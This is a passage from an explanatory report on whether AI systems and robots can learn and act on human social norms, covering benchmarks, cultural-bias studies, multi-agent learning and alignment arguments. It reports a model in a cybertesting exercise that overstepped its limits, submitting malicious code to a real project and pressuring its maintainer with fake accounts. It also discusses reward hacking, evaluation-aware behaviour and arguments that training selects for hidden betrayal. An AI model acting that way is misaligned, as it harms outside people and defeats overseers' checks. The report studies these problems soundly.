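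*Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet and colleagues, 2025) concerns robots more directly. It introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, which check whether a model that controls a robot recognises unsafe or undesirable actions. The researchers generated the situations partly from hospitals' injury reports and partly from pictures of real scenes. A report of a burn, say, can become a question about whether a robot should leave a hot pan within a toddler's reach. They also had models write "constitutions", lists of rules for robots, and amend them by adding exceptions. With the best of these lists, a model's judgments agreed with people's 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with no rules or with rules that people had written.

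DeepMind added videos and more unusual hazards to the tests later in 2025. But high scores on hazards are weak evidence that a model can handle manners. A hot pan burns a child in any household, so a model can predict the danger from general facts about heat and skin, without information about the family. It couldn't work out from physical facts alone that a widow's laundry shouldn't include her husband's cardigan.

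Scores probably fall from written to filmed situations because a written question already picks out the relevant facts. The phrase "talking on the phone in church" gives the two that matter. A video of the same event also shows pews, windows and coats, so the model has to find the phone and identify it as relevant. In *EgoNormia*-style questions, it must then choose an action instead of judging one already described.

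*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with 550 simulated scenes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received a first-person picture and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a place across the road, and had to list the actions they would take. In every scene the model could reach the goal either politely or rudely, for example by using the crossing or by walking straight through the traffic. The instructions didn't mention the norm. The models reached the goal 67.4 per cent of the time but followed the norm only 24.7 per cent.

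The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help. One was the five most relevant entries from NormBank, a collection of 150,000 social rules. Another was a description in words of the relevant objects and people, without any mention of a rule. The description helped more than the rules, which suggests that the model already knew most of the norms but had trouble noticing when one applied. Hints that a specially trained program wrote from the picture also helped more than the retrieved rules.

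The scenes covered only 11 kinds of task, from queueing to turning off taps, and a model could reasonably treat computer-drawn pedestrians as part of the background. Still, given this result, developers would probably achieve more by teaching a robot's model what to look for than by training it on more etiquette books.

### Whose norms?

The raters in Strimling and colleagues' study all lived in the United States, and models may do worse elsewhere. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues gave five of OpenAI's models questions from international values surveys and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models to answer as someone from a particular country, GPT-4 and its successors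 gave answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries and territories. For the rest, the instruction didn't help or made the match worse.

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) that translating questions into another language didn't reliably bring a model's answers closest to the opinions of people who spoke it. A model can therefore write fluent Turkish and still give family advice that reflects Californian norms. Naming a country did shift the answers, but sometimes towards a stereotype.

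Models can also make cultures look more alike than they are. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a questionnaire of 36 moral items and asked them to answer as people from 19 cultures. People's answers varied widely between cultures on loyalty, authority and purity, while Llama 3.1's stayed near the middle. With the smaller Mistral model, naming a different culture made no statistically significant difference to 34 of the 36 answers. But the smaller Qwen model distinguished between cultures on all but two items, so learning from text doesn't necessarily flatten these differences.

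Larger models did not reliably match people's answers more closely. On Münker's measure of distance from those answers, where zero is a perfect match, Mistral improved from 3.49 to 1.04 between its small and large versions, but Qwen got worse, from 0.82 to 1.14. All the models represented Japan poorly. Münker left out the leading commercial models, and better models have appeared since, so his scores are a poor guide to what current systems do.

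Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*. They recruited over 700 people from communities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to theirs. But the people it simulated disagreed with one another less than the real ones did and resembled some subgroups more than others, so a model could match the average Korean answer and still misjudge most individual Koreans.

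Yao and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with surveys like those of Tao and Münker. The general values people endorsed on a questionnaire only weakly predicted what they prioritized in a concrete situation, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Someone may value obedience to parents in general but not when choosing a husband. If questionnaires predict people's judgments that badly, a family in Busan can't learn much from a model's questionnaire score about how a robot would behave in their kitchen.

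People may also hold machines to different norms, which no amount of writing about people would teach a language model. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept. People considered the same division the most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision. But for eight of the 11 possible divisions, they judged the decision less appropriate if a language model had made it. A robot that knew exactly how people expect a neighbour to treat a widow might still misjudge what she would accept from a robot, for instance by hugging her as a neighbour could.

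### Knowing and doing

When Zhao and colleagues added a reminder as vague as "traffic rules" to the instructions, their models followed the norms more often, and stating the exact rule helped further. The models must have already had much of the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it. As the hints became more explicit, fewer of the remaining failures came from overlooking the norm and more came from putting the goal ahead of it.

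A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

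Mistaking its target for part of the exercise can't explain all of the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replays of the situation, the model did often reason that the target was part of the exercise, though on invalid grounds. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The model could produce the right judgment when asked, but that judgment often had no effect on what it did.

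Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real job.

People also fail to follow norms they know. When the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors, ethicists were much more likely than others to say that eating meat was wrong, but about as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal, presumably because they liked the taste. In a model, a likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards finishing the task, because a norm affects the reward only if somebody has thought to include it.

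Stanczak and colleagues compare such a reward to an incomplete contract. A homeowner's contract with a builder may specify a wall and a deadline without forbidding the theft of bricks from next door, because both parties assume the builder won't steal. If the builder were paid only for the finished wall and had no other reason to respect the neighbours, the missing clause would matter a great deal. Developers can't write down every such clause for a machine either, so they would like it to apply the norms it has already learned.

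### Does understanding make alignment easier?

Researchers disagree about how much a model's knowledge of human values contributes to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Stating those values once seemed to be part of the difficulty. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a man who asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine gets her out by blowing up the building. The man forgot to say that he wanted her alive, and if he adds that condition, he will still have left out others.

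Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had largely removed this difficulty. GPT-4 can identify the explosion as a bad way to rescue someone, and it judges most everyday outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Developers can ask a model whether an outcome is acceptable, so they no longer need to list everything people care about. He thought writers who had expected this step to be very hard should become more optimistic.

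Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to know what people meant. Rob Bensinger had put this in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. On their view, the hard part is making a machine act on human wishes, because it can use an accurate picture of those wishes for any purpose, including deceiving people. Barnett answered that he meant people now have a usable judge of outcomes, not merely that machines have private knowledge of them.

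The AISI test is strong evidence for the reply, since the model's answers about harm did so little to restrain it. The test also counts against Heylighen's optimism. He thinks models lack any drive of their own to dominate people, and that the remaining problem is to get them to apply the values they have learned. He accepts that a model might do something unethical while pursuing a user's goal, but expects developers to prevent obvious cases with guardrails. With the guardrails off, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project just to finish a task, which required no wish for power.

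But the same test suggests a use for Barnett's judge. If a model often recognises that an attack is harmful when asked separately, a second copy that only answers that question might prevent many of the attacks. Robot makers could use the same arrangement, with one model planning the chores and another checking the plan against rules like those in the ASIMOV tests.

If developers also train the acting model to satisfy such a judge, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Stanczak and colleagues mention a mild version, in which models learn to write long answers because the scoring favours length, whether or not the answers help. Strimling and colleagues found that different companies' models err in the same direction, so a judge may approve the very actions that the acting model gets wrong, which might include washing the cardigan.

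The claim that understanding was never the hard part also assumes that the machine already has it. Yudkowsky expected understanding to come with enough intelligence, whereas today's models got it from billions of pages in which people judged one another. Someone who builds a machine without those pages would have to find out whether it could know about the widow's feelings before asking whether it cares about them.

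## Could norms be learned again from sensors and interaction?

A robot that had never read about people could still watch them, work beside them and notice when they got angry. Whether it would learn their norms this way depends partly on the norm. It could work out from physics that a hot pan is dangerous, but not which hand people shake with, because that is a convention and either hand would work.

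### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose two simulated cars learn through self-play to pass each other on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Neither the reward nor physics favours a side, so chance determines which one they learn. The cars start with a slight random bias, say to the left, and training strengthens it until they always keep left. This habit would be unsafe in France, where drivers keep right.

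If there are ten independent conventions like this one, and self-play settles each by the equivalent of a coin toss, the chance of matching the human set is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

On average, the cars would match five of the ten. More computing power wouldn't improve the odds, because the simulation contains no information about what humans chose.

The calculation makes relearning look harder than it has to be, though. Real conventions aren't all independent, and some leave physical traces, such as the side of a car that has the steering wheel. A newcomer can also learn from mistakes. If people react to each mistake separately, ten mistakes are enough to learn all ten conventions. The newcomer would have to search through up to 1,024 combinations only if people gave a single verdict on all ten at once. But people don't always react. If a guest offers the wrong hand, the host may say nothing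 and not invite him again. And some mistakes, such as driving on the wrong side, are too dangerous to learn from.

Agents can learn norms by watching people instead of by making mistakes. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2019), Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained agents by self-play while also training them to match a small sample of moves by the group they would later join. The sample greatly improved their chances of settling on the group's conventions. Self-play taught the agents to play well, so they needed the sample only to choose between equally good conventions. They still have to guess any convention that the sample doesn't show. If a group has ten conventions, each with two equally likely options, and the sample shows six, the agents have a 1 in 16 chance of matching the other four.

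Norms for rare events are the hardest to learn by observation. Suppose a household loses a close family member once in 20 years. A robot that watches one household for a year has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing what people do with the belongings of someone who has died. Sutton's argument about copying partly answers this, since 10,000 robots in different households could pool what they saw and would observe about 500 bereavements a year. But families differ in what they do, and many would not want a machine recording them at such a time.

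### When self-taught agents meet people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Good players therefore agree on extra meanings for the hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hengyuan Hu and colleagues tested agents that had learned the game by self-play. The agents scored about 24 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with. They scored about 2.5 with agents from a separate run of the same training program, because the agents in each run had developed their own code. They scored about 9 with people.

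Hu and colleagues then relabelled the colours at random for one of the two players during training, so that the agents couldn't agree on a signal such as "a hint about red means play your newest card". Agents trained this way scored about 16 with people. They had no human data and had learned no human conventions, but they did better because they no longer relied on arbitrary conventions of their own. Avoiding such conventions works well where they are optional, but drivers need one for which side of the road to use.

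The same problem appears in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for every soup they serve. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained agents in five kitchens by self-play, meaning that each agent practiced with copies of itself. The agents worked very well with these copies but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Their play depended on their partner taking a particular route, and they could get stuck when it took another. Carroll and colleagues trained other agents alongside an imitation of human players. When paired with people, in a study of 60 participants, these agents scored significantly higher than the self-play agents.

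Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that the human recordings were not necessary. The researchers trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saved copies of each at the start of training, halfway through and at the end. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these partners, and it learned to adapt to whoever it was working with. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained alongside a model that imitated humans, and they preferred working with it. This is the best evidence that a machine can learn to fit in with people without data about them. But in Overcooked the agent could see its partner's every move and correct a misunderstanding within seconds, and mistakes could do no more harm than delaying a soup.

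The board game Diplomacy is harder, because seven players compete for Europe and nobody can do well without allies. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, which learned a version of the game without messages entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, where it needed no allies. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games. DORA got 11 per cent of the points, when an equal share would have been 14. An agent that started from human games and then improved by self-play got 36 per cent in the same position, but only 3 per cent when it played against six DORAs. DORA did very well among players who shared its habits, so its low score among the SearchBots was not simply due to weak play.

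The next system, Diplodocus, used human games as an anchor. Its training maximised

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the agent's way of playing, τ is an imitation of how people play, and KL measures how far apart the two are. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ the agent just copies people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues report a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, in which two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the ratings.

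The human data used to anchor the Diplomacy agents consisted of moves, not text, so the results support keeping human data of some kind. They are also the strongest experimental evidence against a plan like Ineffable's, which would start with none. AlphaZero could do without human data because chess doesn't require a player to understand allies.

### Working out what people want

Knowing what people do is only part of knowing their norms, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover those reasons. A program takes recordings of someone's actions and a model of what each action does, and outputs a reward function that would make those actions sensible.

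Too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the problem is worse when people may be irrational, because behaviour then depends on both what someone wants and how she turns wants into actions. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person who wants R, a person who wants the opposite of R and always chooses badly, and a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these absurd explanations are among the simplest.

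Suppose a widow has walked past her husband's cardigan every day for two weeks without touching it. She may want it there, or she may want it gone but be unable to face moving it. An observer can't tell which without assumptions about how grief, tiredness and habit affect behavior. We get some of these assumptions from having similar minds and others from what people tell us about themselves. A robot with only sensors and a reward has neither source, and it could ask her only if it had learned to talk.

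*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a related method that needs no recordings. It relies on people having already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a room that someone has been using, she has presumably been walking around it. The program takes a single snapshot of the room and a model of what actions do. For each possible reward function, it calculates how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room in that state. In small simulated grid worlds, the agent learned to go around the vase although nobody had told it to.

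In the widow's bedroom, the method would correctly infer that the cardigan should stay on the chair, because she has had two weeks to move it and hasn't. But it would wrongly infer, for the same reason, that the three dirty mugs should stay where they are.

### Approval, punishment and video

People's reactions can reveal norms better than the state of a room does. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues at DeepMind built agents that learn from such reactions in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2021). Each agent observes which actions others punish, trains a classifier to predict the group's disapproval, and gets a small internal reward for punishing the same actions. In a simulated world where berries grow better if everyone plants the same colour, groups of these agents settled on a colour and enforced it, though the colour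 could differ between groups. The agents learned shared norms, but nothing in the process would have led them to human norms.

Sanctions can also teach individuals things they would struggle to discover alone. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues had agents gather berries, including a poisonous kind that took effect only after a delay. Agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo and others punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped further, since it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. This resembles Henrich's account of cassava, in which people stay safe by following steps they don't understand. But the researchers knew which berry was poisonous and programmed the taboo themselves, so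 the agents learned only to enforce and obey a rule they had been given.

Engineers can also supply the rules directly. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, warn that a reward-maximising robot may reach its goal in a socially unacceptable way. A robot rewarded only for bringing home milk, for instance, gets no reward for paying for it. They write norms in a formal language, such as "must (buyer, pays, cash)", and a program checks whether the robot's behaviour fulfils each norm, violates it or does neither. The results become part of the reward. The same norms work in different shops once someone has specified who the buyer is and what counts as paying. However, somebody has to write down every norm and its exceptions, so the rules still come from human knowledge.

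Video offers far more examples of norms than any list of rules. A system trained on it learns to predict what people will do next, as V-JEPA 2 did for people cooking, and could also learn which actions make bystanders frown. Video also has an advantage over text because it shows people following norms that are too routine to write about.

But the absence of an action from a video doesn't show that the action is forbidden. Dinner guests rarely read their host's post and rarely peel an orange with their left hand, but only reading the post would cause offence. To learn the difference, the system needs footage of somebody breaking the norm and other people reacting, which is scarce when people behave well. Films show plenty of bad behaviour, but their characters react in ways meant to entertain an audience.

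### Raising a robot among people

A more ambitious plan is to have machines learn through interaction with others, as children do. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that today's robots learn in the wrong order. Developers start with language and attach vision and movement to it, whereas a child handles cups before learning the word "fragile". Pezzulo and colleagues suggest training robots through continuous interaction with people and other agents, so that they acquire world models shared with us, including our moral and social norms.

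Pezzulo and colleagues support the proposal with examples from neuroscience rather than an experiment on robots. One example is the systems that regulate the body. An animal constantly estimates whether it is hungry, cold or in pain, and uses these estimates to judge whether things are going well or badly. They think our ability to care about others grows out of these systems, and that robots may need something similar in their basic design because it may be hard to add later.

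They acknowledge that nobody knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, or whether training on ready-made data will ever reach a limit. Neuroscience doesn't yet give engineers a precise method to follow. Training on huge batches of data with graphics processors, which made language models possible, may not suit a robot that learns from one continuous stream of experience.

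The cost of raising a robot like a child would be manageable. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours by age four. Paying someone $20 an hour to spend that long with a robot would cost $320,000, and a company could then copy the result into every robot it sold. It is harder to know whether the robot would learn what a child learns. Parents explain a great deal in words, such as why we don't laugh at a man who walks with a stick, so a robot raised without written text would still depend heavily on language. Children are also born wanting their parents' attention and approval, and a robot's makers would have to build in that motivation.

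### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun has proposed what to build in. In the design he published in 2022, a cost module calculates how uncomfortable each predicted state of the world would be for the machine:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost, IC, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or the violation of a built-in rule. LeCun (2022) describes it in lecture slides as immutable, so training can't change it. The trainable cost, TC, predicts future intrinsic cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the machine's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost over the long run.

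LeCun calls such systems "objective-driven". According to Crest Africa, he said in August 2025 that engineers should hardwire them so that they can act only to complete the objectives we give them, subject to guardrails. The main guardrails he named were submission to humans and empathy, and he added simpler ones like "don't run people over". He compares these to instincts in animals. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he said that such guardrails would make AI safe by construction and compared the task to making aeroplanes safe.

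LeCun's design has an advantage over today's language models. Its planner has to calculate the cost of every action it considers, so a guardrail in the cost function is always included in that calculation. Claude Mythos 5 could generate text stating that an attack would harm people and still carry it out, because nothing forced that judgment to affect the action.

But engineers would have to write each guardrail, and some are much harder to write than others. To protect pedestrians, they can train a detector, test it on millions of images and heavily penalise hitting anyone. Empathy is much harder to build in. LeCun suggests in a 2022 paper that a machine could feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, a passage quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. This would require a program that recognises joy from the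 abstract states of a world model. If the program in effect recognises smiles, the planner will search for the easiest way to produce smiles. A better detector would presumably have to learn from people's descriptions of what makes them happy, and text is the most convenient source of these.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute and wrote the reply to LeCun, thinks this problem affects every system of its kind. Like LeCun and Sutton, he expects language models to give way to another kind of AI. He calls it "brain-like" AI, and it would learn a model of the world, plan with it, and get all its motives from a reward function. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he accepts Silver and Sutton's prediction that powerful AI will have more in common with MuZero than with language models. But he strongly disagrees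 with what he takes to be their view that making it care about people is straightforward. He is unusually pessimistic, and told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he put the chance of disaster at about 90 per cent.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes first asks how a machine could do something as difficult as running a company for years. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Random actions would never succeed, so something must select the good ones. Byrnes thinks only two methods work in practice. One is to imitate people. The other, which he calls consequentialism, is to have a goal and search for actions that achieve it.

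A search of this kind uses whatever works. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes mentions a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A capable machine rewarded when people are happy might drug them, and one penalised for lying may learn to lie without getting caught. A machine with no direct concern for people would treat them as part of its environment, to use or work around.

Learning about norms doesn't make someone care about following them. Byrnes imagines someone watching Ahmed stand in a queue. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who queue get some, and that nobody minds. If she also wants ice cream, she now knows how to get it. But none of these facts makes her want to wait her turn for its own sake. Most of us also feel that we ought to queue, because we are born with drives to fit in and be liked. Byrnes thinks these drives are so familiar that we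 mistake them for part of intelligence.

If Byrnes is right, all the methods for learning norms from behaviour, sanctions and video produce at best a machine that knows what people expect. To make it care, programmers would need a reward function that works like human social instincts, and he says nobody knows how to write one. He thinks a solution exists, because human brains learn from reward and most people are not ruthless. In much of his research, he tries to find out how the brain does this. Pezzulo and colleagues similarly suggest giving robots counterparts to the systems behind empathy and attachment, but they don't provide the code either.

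Another reply draws on Silver and Sutton's proposal to let people's feedback correct the reward. A young system that tried to bully its users into praising it would fail and receive negative feedback, so it might come to dislike bullying before it became strong enough to succeed. This might work, but the system could equally learn to avoid bullying only while people can resist. Its behavior would look the same in either case until people could no longer resist.

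Byrnes's argument also depends on how far ahead a machine can plan. V-JEPA 2-AC is a pure consequentialist in his sense, since it searches for whatever actions bring the camera image closest to the goal, but it is harmless because it can barely plan how to move a cup. Byrnes is arguing about what would happen if LeCun's programme succeeded.

### Why pretrained models are different

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are ruthless, and he attributes this to pretraining. When a network learns that people in a certain situation tend to apologise, it will apologise in that situation too, without any desire to imitate them, because its prediction of the next token is also its output. According to Byrnes, nothing in the brain works like this. A person who can predict what her neighbour will say will say it herself only if she wants to. So a teenager may take up skateboarding when someone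 she admires does it, and lose interest when someone she despises does.

Since most of the kind people in a model's training text are not secretly plotting against anyone, a model that imitates them usually isn't either. The argument works only if the model gets most of its ability from imitation. Byrnes illustrates this with made-up figures for a difficult proof. A random network might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with 0.1 per cent, one that has also trained on human feedback with 1 per cent, and one that has then trained on automatically checked answers with 30 per cent. In bits, pretraining contributes

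log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156

and all the later training contributes

log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the information. But eight bits are enough to select one kind of behaviour out of about 300. If cheating is one of them and the checker can't detect it, reinforcement learning can select it.

Byrnes expects roughly this to happen. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: kindness that stays kind, kindness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and rude or incoherent behaviour. Training on human feedback removes most of the third kind. It doesn't change the ratio between the first two, because they look the same to the people giving the feedback. Reinforcement learning on checked answers then rewards success by any means, and Byrnes thinks this shifts the ratio towards betrayal. Developers can slow the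 shift by fixing tasks that reward cheating, but he doubts they can stop it completely.

The evidence for such a shift is mixed. Byrnes cites users' reports that early reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors, and the Mythos 5 attacks fit his account. Newer Claude models have lower attack rates, which seems to count against this, since Anthropic probably didn't train them with less reinforcement learning. But a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, which is the ambiguity Byrnes describes.

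A better objection, from a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is that reinforcement learning might produce a machine that pursues results but keeps human-like goals, because it started from an imitation of people. After all, people pursue results too, mostly without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed simulation and invent new sciences. They would have to keep revising what they know, and they would need some way to choose which revisions to keep. Keeping the revisions that work would gradually weaken the influence of the original human text, while keeping those that merely seem right to the models would let errors accumulate and make the models worse.

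Byrnes's argument is plausible over centuries, but it leaves open how quickly the influence fades. The models could also use their inherited values to judge which changes to accept, as people do when they reject a profitable but cruel idea. Byrnes's thought experiment assumes that those values lose out every time, but he would have to show it.

In February 2026 he argued that language models could get far beyond human knowledge only by becoming consequentialists, and would otherwise remain imitators. Since then, language models have disproved one long-standing conjecture and proved another. If he is right, these results suggest that they are already moving towards the kind of system he fears, without a new architecture. The results don't prove this, because a model can search relentlessly for a proof without being ruthless towards people.

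Byrnes's case for pretrained models is a case for imitation, and machines can imitate more than text. A robot that learns to copy the recorded movements of human operators also turns observations of people directly into behaviour, and may pick up some of their gentleness with a sleeping child's blanket. OpenAI's Minecraft agent learned to imitate people from ordinary video. LeCun's planner wouldn't learn to act like people from the same footage, because it uses video only to predict what will happen and selects its actions using the cost function.

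## What language training adds to robots

Robots offer the most direct test of what would be lost without language models, because researchers can train the same robot arm on the same recordings twice, once starting from a network that has learned from text and once without that network. Removing one ingredient to see how much worse the result gets is called an ablation.

Ablations are easy to misread, though. Most of the pretrained networks in robots learned from pictures as well as text, and restarting from random weights removes what they learned from both. Many robots that supposedly use no language model still receive their instructions through a network trained on text.

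### Choosing the next skill

In 2022 language models could suggest how to clean up a spill, but they didn't know what a particular robot could do or what was in front of it. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by giving Google's PaLM model a fixed menu of short skills, such as "find a sponge". Their system, SayCan, chose the skill with the highest value of

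p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(skill will succeed | present state)

The first probability is the one the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of a plan. The second comes from a value function, which the researchers trained in a simulator by temporal difference learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the sponge is out of sight. With made-up numbers, the scores might be:

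| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.0008 |

The robot goes to find a sponge. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up might score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

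Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84 per cent of them, and the robot completed 74 per cent. Without the value function, only 67 per cent of the plans were correct. The drop was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding a can. For these, the share of correct plans fell from 64 to 18 per cent.

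Removing the language model hurt performance far more. When the researchers gave each instruction directly to the controller that performed the skills, it completed none of the 101 instructions. When they matched each instruction to the most similar known command, the robot completed 9 per cent, all of them requests for a single skill. But the zero exaggerates the language model's contribution, because the controller had trained only on short commands. The controller also received its commands through a sentence encoder, a smaller network trained on text, so even this version of the robot included some language training.

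SayCan's language model mostly contributed common sense and the order of steps. When asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the robot brought water and an apple. In a real kitchen, it planned 81 per cent of the instructions correctly but completed only 60 per cent. Errors add up over the steps of a physical plan, as they do over the tokens a language model generates.

SayCan would work poorly for choosing what to leave alone in the widow's bedroom. Its value function would give "pick up the cardigan" a high score, because a cardigan on a chair is easy to grasp. Only a low score from the language model, PaLM, could stop the robot from picking it up, and PaLM received no images of the room.

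A fixed menu also becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. With 100 objects and 100 places to put them, there are 10,000 commands of the form "put the cup on the shelf", and SayCan would have to score them all. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies the two kinds of probability at every token. In the simplest case, where each object and place is one token, the program compares 100 objects and then 100 places. The second model has to score unfinished commands, so it gives "pick up" a high score if the robot can reach any object, and distinguishes between objects only when the command names one.

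Huang and colleagues could also multiply in further scores, for safety or for a particular user's preferences. One of their simulated tasks was to pack food and utensils into boxes while respecting both. A safety score of zero rules out a word, however high its probability under the language model. This is useful for enforcing a hard rule, but somebody has to supply the rule, as with LeCun's guardrails.

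### From words to movements

A vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements directly instead of choosing from a menu. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained models that could already answer questions about pictures to also answer what the robot should do next. The answer is a string of eight numbers. One controls whether the task ends, six change the position and angle of the gripper, and the last opens or closes it. Each movement has 256 possible values. If the gripper could travel up to five centimetres either way along an axis, the values would be about 0.4 millimetres apart.

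The numbers are tokens, so the network predicts a movement the same way it predicts a word. The examples came from 13 robots that people had guided through tasks in an office kitchen over 17 months. During this training, the researchers kept mixing in the original web data, mostly pictures with text, so that the network would keep what it had learned from that data.

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. On more than 200 familiar instructions, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier controller that was not built on a vision-language model. On over 280 tasks with new objects, backgrounds or rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on instructions that needed ideas that were not in the robot recordings, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can to the person wearing glasses.

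RT-2 was hundreds of times larger than RT-1, so the ablations are a fairer test. All the figures below are average success rates in unfamiliar conditions:

| Training | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from random weights | 9% | not tested |
| Pretrained, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

Pretraining made a very large difference, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of it came from the text and how much from the pictures. RT-2 could apply movements from its recordings to unfamiliar objects, but pretraining didn't teach it any new movements.

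In 2025, the robot company Physical Intelligence tested how much web data helped π0.5, a model whose robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data. The company normally trained the model on a mix of robot data and web data, such as captioned pictures and questions about them. Without the web data, the robots did the chores about as well as before when the objects were of familiar kinds. They did worse when someone named a kind of object that was missing from the robot data, and they were also worse at deciding which step of a chore came next. However, both versions started from a pretrained vision-language model, so the experiment measured the benefit of continuing to train on web data, not what a robot would lose if it had never had any.

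### Does a better language model make a better controller?

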